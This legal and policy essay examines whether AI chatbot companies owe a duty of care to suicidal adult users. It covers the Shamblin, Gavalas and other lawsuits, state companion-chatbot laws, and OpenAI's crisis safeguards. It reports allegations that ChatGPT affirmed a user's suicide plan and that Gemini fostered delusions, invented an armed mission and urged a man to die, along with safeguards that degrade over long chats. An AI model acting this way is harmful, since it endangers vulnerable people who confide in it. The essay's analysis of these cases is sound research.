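Five of the original eight cases concern deaths, and three of the dead were adults: Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. Enneking was 26 and lived in Florida, and Ceccanti was 48 and lived in Oregon, according to the plaintiffs' announcement on Business Wire (2025). Enneking's mother and Ceccanti's wife allege that ChatGPT caused delusions and suicidal thoughts that led to the deaths. Both women rely on the law against encouraging suicide, but only Shamblin's parents allege manslaughter, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT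 Product Liability Cases* notes. Volokh warns that the petition is a partisan document.

Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, who had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes seven claims, with no separate claim based on a criminal statute. It relies mainly on defective design and failure to warn.

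Four more private suits followed in San Francisco on October 14. James Gates, Garrett Works and Mariah Hill sued in their own names, and the fourth concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the lawyers expect all four to join the coordinated proceeding.

On the same day, eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but the alleged harms include the chatbot promoting suicide or failing to discourage it. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. A claim that a company misled the public does not depend on a duty of care to a particular user, so the states may succeed even if the families fail. But the states would have to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and a state's victory would not establish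 who was responsible for any one death.

### Paul Hebert's notices

Unlike most of the other suits, Paul Hebert's raises the question of what happens when a user tells the company, and not just the chatbot, about their distress. Hebert, who founded a group called the AI Recovery Collective, sued OpenAI and Altman on May 6, 2026, over psychological harm he allegedly suffered in 2025. He alleges that he sent the company four notifications about suicide that year and received no response, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. His six claims include product liability and emotional distress.

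If an OpenAI employee read a message in which Hebert stated a plan, the company had the kind of actual knowledge that *Nguyen* requires, and nobody would need to argue over whether a machine can "know" something. Much would depend on the wording of the notices and where they went. A general complaint that ChatGPT makes people suicidal is little evidence that a particular person is in danger, and a support inbox may hold thousands of unread messages. Still, a company that invites reports and does not read them cannot easily claim ignorance. Hebert can also testify about what he wrote, whereas the families of the dead have to reconstruct their relatives' messages.

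Under *Nally*, even clear knowledge of the danger would not create a special relationship in California, so Hebert's notices might matter more as evidence of carelessness. A jury could ask why OpenAI, once warned, changed nothing about how its product treated him.

### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, on March 4, 2026, in the federal court in San Jose, California. His son Jonathan, who lived in Florida, had died by suicide on October 2, 2025. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* reports that the suit was the first wrongful-death case over Gemini and that Jonathan had no documented history of mental health problems.

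Over about two months, Gavalas developed an intense relationship with Gemini. He named it "Xia," and it called him its husband. His father alleges that Gemini convinced him that it was a conscious superintelligence and that he had to free it from captivity. It allegedly told him that federal agents were investigating him and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset," as ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* reports. He went armed to a place near Miami International Airport on a mission that Gemini had invented. After the mission failed, Gemini allegedly urged him to end his life so that they could be together.

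According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*, the central accusation is that Gemini's design exploits emotional vulnerability to keep people talking and that Google failed to intervene. The suit claims faulty design, negligence and wrongful death. It also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account at least 38 times for sensitive content without suspending it, according to Particle.news' *Father Sues Google, Alleging Gemini Led Son to Suicide After Real-World 'Missions'*.

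The flags could show that Google had reason to look at what was happening. Their weight depends on what triggered them, because a flag for violent or sexual material would be little evidence of a suicide risk. If no person saw the flags, Google would also argue that it had no actual knowledge, as a college might about an unread alert.

Google's public answer was that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had repeatedly referred Gavalas to crisis hotlines.

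### Whether a crisis line is enough

Google's answer is strong if the only complaint is that the company failed to help, because giving out a crisis number several times is more than *Nally* required of the pastors. Under a rule like the one in *Nguyen*, though, displaying the number would be only the first step Google had to take.

The referrals are a much weaker defense if Gemini made the crisis worse. A bar that gives a drunk customer a taxi company's number and keeps serving drinks has not taken reasonable care. The number is relevant because the customer could have used it, but the bar must also answer for the drinks. Similarly, Google would still have to defend any replies between the referrals that supported a delusion or praised a plan.

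Gavalas's alleged delusion makes Google's two points less reassuring. He believed that Gemini was a conscious AI, so a reminder that it was an AI would not have contradicted him. He also believed that federal agents were after him and that his father was a spy, which would have given him reason, however unfounded, not to call a stranger on a hotline. If Gemini gave him those beliefs, it undermined its own advice to call.

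Shamblin's case follows the same pattern, with fewer referrals. His parents count one mention of the crisis line in the last conversation, compared with more than 60 uses of "bro" and five of "I love you." During the last minutes, the automatic safety message interrupted the conversation five times, and the next reply was affectionate again. A user in that state seems unlikely to take the warning more seriously than a chatbot that talks like a friend.

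Google could argue that ending the conversation after each referral would have been worse. Some people who will not call a hotline may stay alive partly because they can keep talking, and cutting them off would abandon them. It would also teach users to hide their feelings, as automatic leave may teach students to do. This is a good argument against requiring a chatbot to stop talking, but it does not justify continuing in the same role. The chatbot can keep talking while dropping the romance or the invented mission, declining to approve of the plan and returning to the subject of help.

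On causation, Google would argue that Jonathan Gavalas ignored every referral and would have ignored another safeguard too. His father could reply that the referrals were never tested on their own, because the rest of Gemini's messages allegedly contradicted them. An alert to a relative or a suspended account would also not have depended on Jonathan deciding to seek help.

### No duty to an adult stranger

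The companies' simplest defence is that they have no special relationship with an adult user. Under *Brown*, a California judge who finds no special relationship or other source of a duty to protect must end the duty analysis there. According to the plaintiffs' own petition, OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. A company cannot easily have a special relationship with that many people, most of whom it will never identify, and a duty to watch for danger would mean reading adults' private conversations.

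OpenAI pleaded ignorance in the Florida State University shooting case in September 2026, according to Law360. That defense would be weaker against Shamblin's parents, because their son described his plan to ChatGPT hours before he died. OpenAI also argued in the Florida case that it had no duty to warn, and that argument still holds against Shamblin's parents because in California knowledge alone does not create such a duty.

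To get around this, the families argue that the chatbot's replies were the company's own conduct. If a judge agrees, the missing alert becomes relevant again. A company whose chatbot had talked a young man out of answering his parents might have to address the danger it had helped create, as a driver must after a collision. The scale of the service then counts against the company, because even a fault that affects a tiny share of 700 million users affects many people.

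### Existing illness and the terms of use

OpenAI has already used two further defences in the Raine case. In its November 2025 answer, it said the boy had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, which forbid using the product for self-harm.

OpenAI could use Shamblin's history to dispute that ChatGPT caused his depression. He told his parents in 2023 that he had considered suicide in high school. He was taking antidepressants and was worried about finding a job. His parents blame the change in ChatGPT in late 2024 for his depression, but he may have turned to the chatbot because he was already depressed and withdrawing from everyone else. He said in July that he had been using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m., which fits either account.

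An earlier illness does not automatically defeat the claim. A defendant generally has to take its victims as it finds them, and under California law the conduct must be a substantial factor in the death but need not be the only one. The illness matters most if the chatbot merely failed to improve things, and least on the last night of Shamblin's life, when ChatGPT allegedly argued against a reason to live that he had raised himself. Google has a weaker argument here because Gavalas had no documented history of illness, though he may have had an undocumented one.

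The companies could rely on their terms of use both as a contract and as a rule about proper use. Shamblin's parents respond that they never agreed to anything and that any agreement with their son was unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. The fact that they didn't agree helps the claim for their own loss more than the claims they inherited from him, which are subject to whatever he accepted. California also refuses to enforce a contract that excuses a party's own fraud or willful injury.

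A ban on suicidal conversations does little to establish what counts as proper use, because people in crisis will predictably confide in a product that invites them to. Unlike a college that bans drinking, the provider also takes part in every forbidden conversation. If OpenAI's software detects a user breaking the rule and responds warmly, the company can hardly argue that the user was misusing the product in an unforeseeable way.

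### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment defence that Character Technologies raised in *Garcia* is stronger when the user is an adult, because the state has more power to protect children from speech than adults. Adults have a right to read about and discuss death, and a company that feared a lawsuit after every such exchange might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide at all, even with novelists, philosophers and grieving relatives.

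*McCollum* is the precedent that helps the companies most. The case concerned a 19-year-old's death and songs about suicide, and the court held that the First Amendment protected the records and that Ozzy Osbourne and his label owed the young man no duty. But the court's reasoning supports a different result for a chatbot. It noted that Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier for the general public, and that nobody was urging a particular listener to act in real time. In *Shamblin*, ChatGPT was answering one man about his own plan on the night he meant to carry it out. A judge who found that ChatGPT's output was speech could still treat those replies as unprotected, while protecting a general conversation about suicide.

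Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which is why a social network is usually not liable for a user's post. A chatbot company can argue that its model's output is also information provided by others, because the model rearranges text written by millions of people and responds to what the user typed.

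I find little in the statute's wording to support that.

Section 230's immunity covers information "provided by another" party, and the law treats anyone even partly responsible for creating content as its provider. No third party wrote the replies that Shamblin received. The companies have a stronger defense where a chatbot repeats a web page word for word. Claims about design can also avoid Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because they were challenging the product's design and not anything a user had published. That ruling binds the judge in the Gavalas case.

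### The orders so far

*Lyons v. OpenAI* is the federal counterpart of the Adams case in San Francisco. It also covers the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate is among the plaintiffs, who allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 the judge refused to pause the case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The order allowed the federal suit to proceed alongside the state one, but did not decide whether OpenAI owed Soelberg or his mother a duty of care.

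By late April 2026, Google had filed neither an answer nor a motion in the Gavalas case, and the court had set a first planning conference for June 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on duty since. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described the families in the San Francisco litigation on December 1 as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

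Schulman or either federal court could therefore give the first answer for an adult user. A ruling by Schulman would reach the most people, but as a trial judge's decision it would not bind either federal court.

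## The California and New York companion chatbot laws

While judges considered the first chatbot lawsuits, New York and California passed laws that now require companies running companion chatbots to have a protocol for users, adults as well as children, who express suicidal thoughts. This requirement applies to many more people than the *Nguyen* duty would, but it is much less demanding.

### What each law requires

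New York enacted its law first, in May 2025, as part of a much longer bill, according to the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The law, now Article 47 of the General Business Law, covers an "AI companion," meaning a system designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship. A system meets this definition only if it remembers earlier conversations and preferences, asks emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

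The central duty, in section 1701 (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025), is that a companion must have a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. At a minimum, the software must detect such statements and refer the user to a crisis service, such as the national 988 hotline.

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243) in October 2025. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, humanlike replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs." An operator may not let such a chatbot engage with users without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

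| | California (SB 243) | New York (Article 47) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled | At the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours |
| Publication | The protocol, on the operator's website | None |
| Reports to the state | Yearly from July 1, 2027, with the number of crisis referrals and details of the protocols | None |
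| Who can go to court | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| What they can win | An injunction, attorney's fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | An injunction and up to $15,000 a day, which goes to a suicide prevention fund |

In both laws the "operator" is the provider. A developer that only supplies the underlying model probably has no duties under either.

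New York's Article 47 does not distinguish between users by age. California's SB 243 also protects adults, except for a few duties toward users the operator knows to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, and a general warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

### Whether a general-purpose assistant is a companion

ChatGPT seems to fit California's definition. It replies in a humanlike way, can remember earlier conversations, and some people do go to it for company. The test is what the chatbot is capable of, so it matters little that OpenAI sells it for other purposes. The law exempts a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, research or technical assistance, but that exemption does not cover an assistant that will talk about anything. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck (2026) thinks the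 definition may capture tutors and assistants whose main function is not companionship. Before the law passed, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that even a "study buddy" on a learning platform could meet the definition.

A company could still dispute the meaning of "social needs," which the law does not define, or argue that an assistant without memory cannot sustain a relationship.

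New York's definition is harder to satisfy because a chatbot must have all three features. The memory and friendly manner that Zane Shamblin's parents describe would largely satisfy the first and third. The second, asking unprompted questions, is harder to establish. A company would say that its assistant waits for the user to write and then answers. But the law refers to questions that "go beyond a direct response to a user prompt," so a chatbot that is asked to fix an email and then asks whether the user feels lonely may meet this requirement.

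New York also exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general-purpose assistant could well qualify, depending on how its maker advertises it. Article 48, the state's newer law on minors, will not help an adult plaintiff. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), it covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs," with limited exceptions. A company could argue that the legislature knew how to write a broad definition and chose a narrower one for Article 47.

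ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude probably fall under the California law and only arguably under New York's. That uncertainty is a serious weakness in New York's law, because distressed adults often use general-purpose assistants. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites a British survey in which two thirds of the adults who had used a chatbot to support their mental health had used a general-purpose assistant, not a dedicated mental health app.

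### The same referral for a passing thought and a plan

Both chatbot laws apply as soon as a user expresses suicidal thoughts, which would not be enough to create a duty under *Nguyen*. Legislators could set this lower threshold because software can show a hotline number to any number of people at almost no cost.

However, the required response is the same regardless of the level of danger. Someone who mentions sometimes wishing not to wake up and someone who has written a note and chosen a night are both entitled to a referral. Neither law requires a person to read the conversation, call an emergency contact or send help. *Nguyen* requires a further step when a student refuses care, but the two laws specify nothing more for a chatbot user who ignores the referral.

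New York's law leaves some room to argue that operators must do more than refer users to a crisis line. The protocol must include reasonable efforts at "addressing" the danger, and its list of steps is not exhaustive. The attorney general could say that repeating a phone number to a user who has announced a plan is not a reasonable effort.

California's law also covers what the chatbot itself says, because the protocol must aim to prevent suicide content. Praise for a suicide note would seem to qualify. But the operator's duty is to maintain a protocol, and a company whose protocol failed once will argue that it had complied. A family would have to respond that a company is not maintaining a protocol that its software routinely fails to follow.

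The laws remove one advantage a company could gain from not knowing that a user is suicidal. Nobody at MIT had to ask Han Nguyen whether he had a plan, but a New York operator must look for suicidal statements, and a California operator must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." A company that grades severity, as the Columbia scale does, will have a record that a particular user reached the level of having a plan. Even if nobody read the record, the company could hardly say that it had no way to know.

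The California and New York laws may not protect people who never mention suicide directly. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* criticizes both laws for covering only expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, and so missing distress that emerges gradually. It cites a test in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1 percent of explicit statements of suicidal ideation but 51.9 percent of implicit ones. An implicit statement may still be an "expression" in the legal sense, but a company could plausibly say that its software missed it despite reasonable efforts to detect it.

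### Using the laws in a negligence suit

A breach of the chatbot laws could support a claim of negligence per se, as criminal statutes do in the Shamblin suit. Under that rule, a pedestrian hit by a driver who ran a red light does not have to persuade a jury that a careful driver would have stopped. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code presumes carelessness when four things are true:

1. The defendant violated a statute.
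2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The injury was of the kind the statute aimed to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the group the statute aimed to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

Suppose a chatbot covered by SB 243 never gives a suicidal adult a crisis number, and the adult dies. The third condition looks easy to meet, because the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes the bill as targeting emotional manipulation by companion chatbots, particularly in their responses to self-harm and suicidal ideation. The fourth also looks easy to meet, because the protocol protects "users," and the bill uses "minor" in provisions meant only for minors. Causation would be the hard part, as it was for most of the families who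 sued colleges.

SB 243 does not rule out this use. Section 22606 keeps all duties under other law in place, so an operator that follows the statute can still be negligent. A 2026 California law on children and chatbots expressly bars private plaintiffs from using violations in unfair competition suits, but SB 243 has no such clause.

A family might also sue under SB 243 directly, but it is unclear whether the parents of an adult who died have themselves suffered "injury in fact" from the violation or would have to rely on a claim inherited from their child. The minimum of $1,000 per violation is small for a death case, but the total could be large if many users sued together. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes the potential for significant damage claims. If 100,000 users could each show an injury and a single violation, the minimum would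 come to $100 million.

The plaintiff would still have to establish a duty, but SB 243 may help with that too. Under *Brown*, a duty to protect can arise from something other than a special relationship, and a statute that orders companies to refer suicidal users to help is a good candidate. SB 243 also weakens *Nally* as a precedent, because the legislature has required companion chatbot companies to make the kind of referral that Chief Justice Lucas declined to require of pastors.

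The argument is weaker in New York. Courts there generally treat the violation of a state statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence per se, but they hesitate to let private people enforce a law when the legislature gave that job to an official. Article 47 gives enforcement to the attorney general, and it has no clause preserving other claims, as California's section 22606 does.

Neither law applies to the best-known adult cases, those of Shamblin and Jonathan Gavalas, because both died before either law took effect. Their families can cite the laws only as evidence that a protocol was practical.

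### What 2026 added for adults

Washington and Oregon passed laws in March 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027. Both protect users of any age and improve on California's wording. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires an operator to have a protocol that it "maintains and implements," so a protocol that exists only on paper is not enough. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it, and to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. It must tell every user that the chatbot is artificial at the start and at least every three hours. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which also allows private suits.

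Oregon has the strictest requirements for responding to suicidal users. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers suicidal "intent" as well as ideation. If a user keeps expressing either after getting the hotline number, the operator's protocol must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices. Gluck points out that the law does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether a person must step in. Still, a chatbot that only repeated the number would have trouble complying. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The drawback is that the law defines the chatbots it covers much as New York's does, which may leave out general-purpose assistants.

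California has since focused mostly on children. SB 1119, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026, deletes the minors-only duties from SB 243's main section and puts a much longer list in a new chapter (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, an operator that finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide by a child must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a streamlined way to reach a crisis line. This resembles the idea in *Nguyen* that a stronger warning calls for a stronger response, but the legislature did not extend the requirement to adults.

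Some adults will receive the children's protections, because an operator that does not determine users' ages must give them to everyone. The protections include a default limit of two hours a day, so most companies will presumably prefer to check ages. Even adults who receive them could not sue under the new chapter, because it gives private claims only to children. New York's Article 48, which takes effect on January 1, likewise protects minors and users whose age the company has not checked.

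Congress has done little, Levy reported for the Associated Press in late October (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The Trump administration has asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). That request does not cover protections for adults, which would be more exposed if Congress overrode state AI laws.

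Britain's law has a different gap. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* reports that the Online Safety Act now applies to generative AI services but that general-purpose assistants have fallen outside its narrow definitions. If Parliament closed this gap, providers would have to reduce content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm. That duty would cover what a chatbot tells people but would not by itself require anyone to respond to a person in danger.

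### Enforcement so far

No court appears to have applied Article 47 or SB 243. States have instead sued OpenAI under older consumer protection laws. The eight that sued in October were Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they accuse it of deceiving adults as well.

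Oregon followed with its own suit against OpenAI on November 17, six weeks before its chatbot law takes effect. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the suit is about minors and seeks at least $2.035 billion. The older laws are more useful to a prosecutor because they already covered the conduct when it happened and don't require proof that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

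### The objections

Companies complain most about the laws' breadth. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, predicts that the broad definitions will conflict with the spread of chatbots through the economy. That worry is fair for break reminders on a tax assistant, but less persuasive for a crisis number, which is easy to add and does no harm to a user who doesn't need it. Oregon's narrower definition avoids the problem by leaving out products that suicidal people use.

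Trade groups opposed SB 1119 on similar grounds. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, TechNet objected to its overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network thought the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The final law removed the duplicate duties and exempts companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue from its audits until 2032. SB 243's protocol requirement has no exemption for small companies, which seems right because a crisis is no less dangerous when the user is on a small app.

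The free-speech objection to these laws is the one FIRE and TechFreedom raised about *Garcia*, that a state cannot freely dictate a chatbot's output if that output is speech. Companies could cite *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), in which the US Supreme Court sided with anti-abortion clinics that California had ordered to tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. But a suicide hotline is far less controversial than abortion, and courts are more lenient about requirements to state plain facts. SB 243's ban on "suicide" content is more vulnerable because, read literally, it could cover a conversation about *Hamlet*. Washington's and Oregon's laws are easier to defend because they target content that encourages self-harm or, in Washington, describes how to do it.

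Privacy is the harder objection. To comply, a company must screen adults' most intimate conversations and, in California, measure how suicidal they seem. Supporters can reply that the software processes every message anyway, that neither law requires the company to report a user to anyone, and that California bars its required reports from identifying users. But the company still holds the record. After Character.AI went bankrupt, the Illinois Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that 40 attorneys general had filed a notice asking for protections in any sale of the business, partly because they were concerned about what a buyer might do with users' private conversations about their mental health. Neither SB 243 nor Article 47 limits how long an operator may keep a record that an adult was suicidal, or who may buy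 it.

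## OpenAI's safeguards for users in crisis: what they do and whether they work

California and New York require companies to have a protocol for suicidal users but let the companies design most of it. OpenAI has described its protocol in a series of posts that began in August 2025. Outside researchers have since tested how ChatGPT and its competitors respond to people in distress, with mixed results.

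### From detection to response

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with sympathy. When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT should refer them to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI also uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block replies that go against this training.

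OpenAI admitted in the same post that both safeguards can fail. Its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was and let through replies they should have blocked. The effect of the training can also weaken over a long exchange, so ChatGPT may give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but break its own rules many messages later. Zane Shamblin's parents describe a similar decline. Anyone harmed after August 2025 can cite the post as evidence that the company knew of the problem.

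By October 2025 OpenAI was also moving sensitive conversations to models it considered safer, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In May 2026 it announced "safety summaries," short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs for ChatGPT to use in later chats, and that OpenAI keeps for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, on difficult internal tests about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50 percent in long conversations and by 39 percent across separate ones. It does not give the starting rates, so a relative gain of 50 percent could mean a rise from 60 percent to 90 percent or from 20 percent to 30 percent.

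All of these steps are automatic. OpenAI added a human one for adults in May 2026 with Trusted Contact, an optional feature. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one adult in the settings, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. Software flags a conversation in which the user seems to be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
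3. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to reach out first.
4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no transcript.

Trusted Contact is close to what *Nguyen* requires of a university when a suicidal student refuses care, and to the alert that Shamblin's parents want. Shamblin's last conversation was long enough that an alert sent after a one-hour review could have reached his parents in time, but only if he had already named one of them as his contact. In its posts, OpenAI describes no equivalent step for an adult who has named no contact and threatens to harm only themselves.

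For those who enroll, the feature looks like an undertaking, because they may reasonably count on OpenAI to make the call. It is unclear whether the feature works. It builds on an older system that alerts parents when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that this older system failed. The reported failure gives reason to doubt the adult version, though it did not test that version.

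OpenAI said in August 2025 that it does not call the police about users who threaten only themselves, citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions." If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers read the conversation and may contact the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the policy on violence at length but does not restate the one on self-harm, so the 2025 policy appears to stand. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, all apparently about violence. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not listed the figures it will include.

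Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) contrasts this policy with a therapist's duty. It recounts the death of a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT for help with a suicide note, and says that a human therapist would have had to report the danger. That overstates the duty in California, where *Bellah v. Greenson* held that a psychiatrist did not have to warn a suicidal patient's parents.

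Anthropic and Google also aim to steer suicidal users toward help. Google pointed to Gemini's hotline referrals in its response to the Gavalas suit. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* says Anthropic works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56 percent for Opus 4.1. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should offer information a user would want even if they have not asked for it, while under OpenAI's, its models should never override what the user has asked for. That difference could matter when someone mentions their distress while asking for help with an email.

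### Why most alarms would be false

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Researchers were still citing the estimate in November 2026. These conversations are very close to the category that creates a duty under *Nguyen*. A university with 10,000 students might learn of a few such cases in a term.

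OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can alter the figure a lot. Anthropic has no directly comparable estimate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. They counted conversations rather than people, though, and vulnerability covers much more than suicide.

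Even a good detector will raise many false alarms when it looks for something this rare. OpenAI's posts give no error rates for its own system, so suppose that a detector catches 90 percent of the users at risk and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, with OpenAI's rate of 0.15 percent, one week would look like this:

| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
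| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

The detector raises 11,335 alarms, and only about 12 percent of them are correct. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its system to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people at risk. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of people not at risk and caught 60 percent of those at risk, nearly half of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 600 people instead of 150.

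A precision of 12 percent is good enough for showing a hotline number. The 9,985 people who did not need the number lose a few seconds and may be mildly annoyed, but it reaches the 1,350 who might need it.

Sending police on the same evidence would mean more than seven mistaken visits for every correct one. Human review would help. If reviewers confirmed 90 percent of the true alarms and wrongly confirmed 5 percent of the false ones, 1,215 correct cases and 499 mistaken ones would remain per million users, so about seven in ten would be correct. Across 800 million users, the mistaken cases would still come to about 400,000 a week.

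At ten minutes each, reviewing all nine million weekly alarms would also take about 38,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI can presumably manage with a small team because it reviews alarms only for users who have enrolled a contact, or because it uses a much higher threshold for an alarm than this example does.

A correct alarm also shows only that someone has talked about a plan, and most people who do so will not act on it. Even clinicians who meet their patients in person cannot reliably tell which of them will. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88 percent of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

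An unwanted police visit can do serious harm. Officers may force their way in, handcuff a frightened person, or take them to a hospital against their will, and some visits in the United States have ended in shootings. Neighbors and landlords may find out. Someone in a psychotic episode who believes that the government is after them, as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly did, could take the officers' arrival as proof. A visit may also achieve little, as Shamblin's case suggests.

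Still, these are mainly reasons not to call the police automatically. If a reviewer reads a message saying that a user will act tonight, and nobody else knows, a police visit may be the only way to reach them in time. *Nguyen* requires this of universities, but a chatbot company would first have to find out where the user is.

### What people want when they turn to a chatbot

People who confide in a chatbot are often avoiding other people. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, two thirds of whom had used ChatGPT, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. A third of the respondents said they feared being judged by the people they might have told, and a quarter did not want to burden anyone. About a third had no friend or professional available at the time.

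The crisis often began with someone close to them. Forty percent described a distressing event in a relationship, such as a partner's infidelity or a fight with family. One person's only support was the boyfriend causing their distress. A user in that position might have named him as their trusted contact months earlier, and OpenAI would then send its message to him. Users can change their contact at any time, but few will open the settings menu in the middle of a crisis.

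After talking to the chatbot, 60 percent of the respondents took a step that clinicians consider helpful: 22 percent tried a coping technique it suggested, 20 percent sought professional care, and 18 percent talked to a friend or relative. Another 16 percent went to sleep. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person was frustrated that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline."

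These results are weak evidence of how often chatbots help. The respondents volunteered through a mental health charity, described their experiences from memory, and were mostly satisfied. Only four said they had been actively suicidal, and a survey cannot include anyone who died. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have called a friend anyway.

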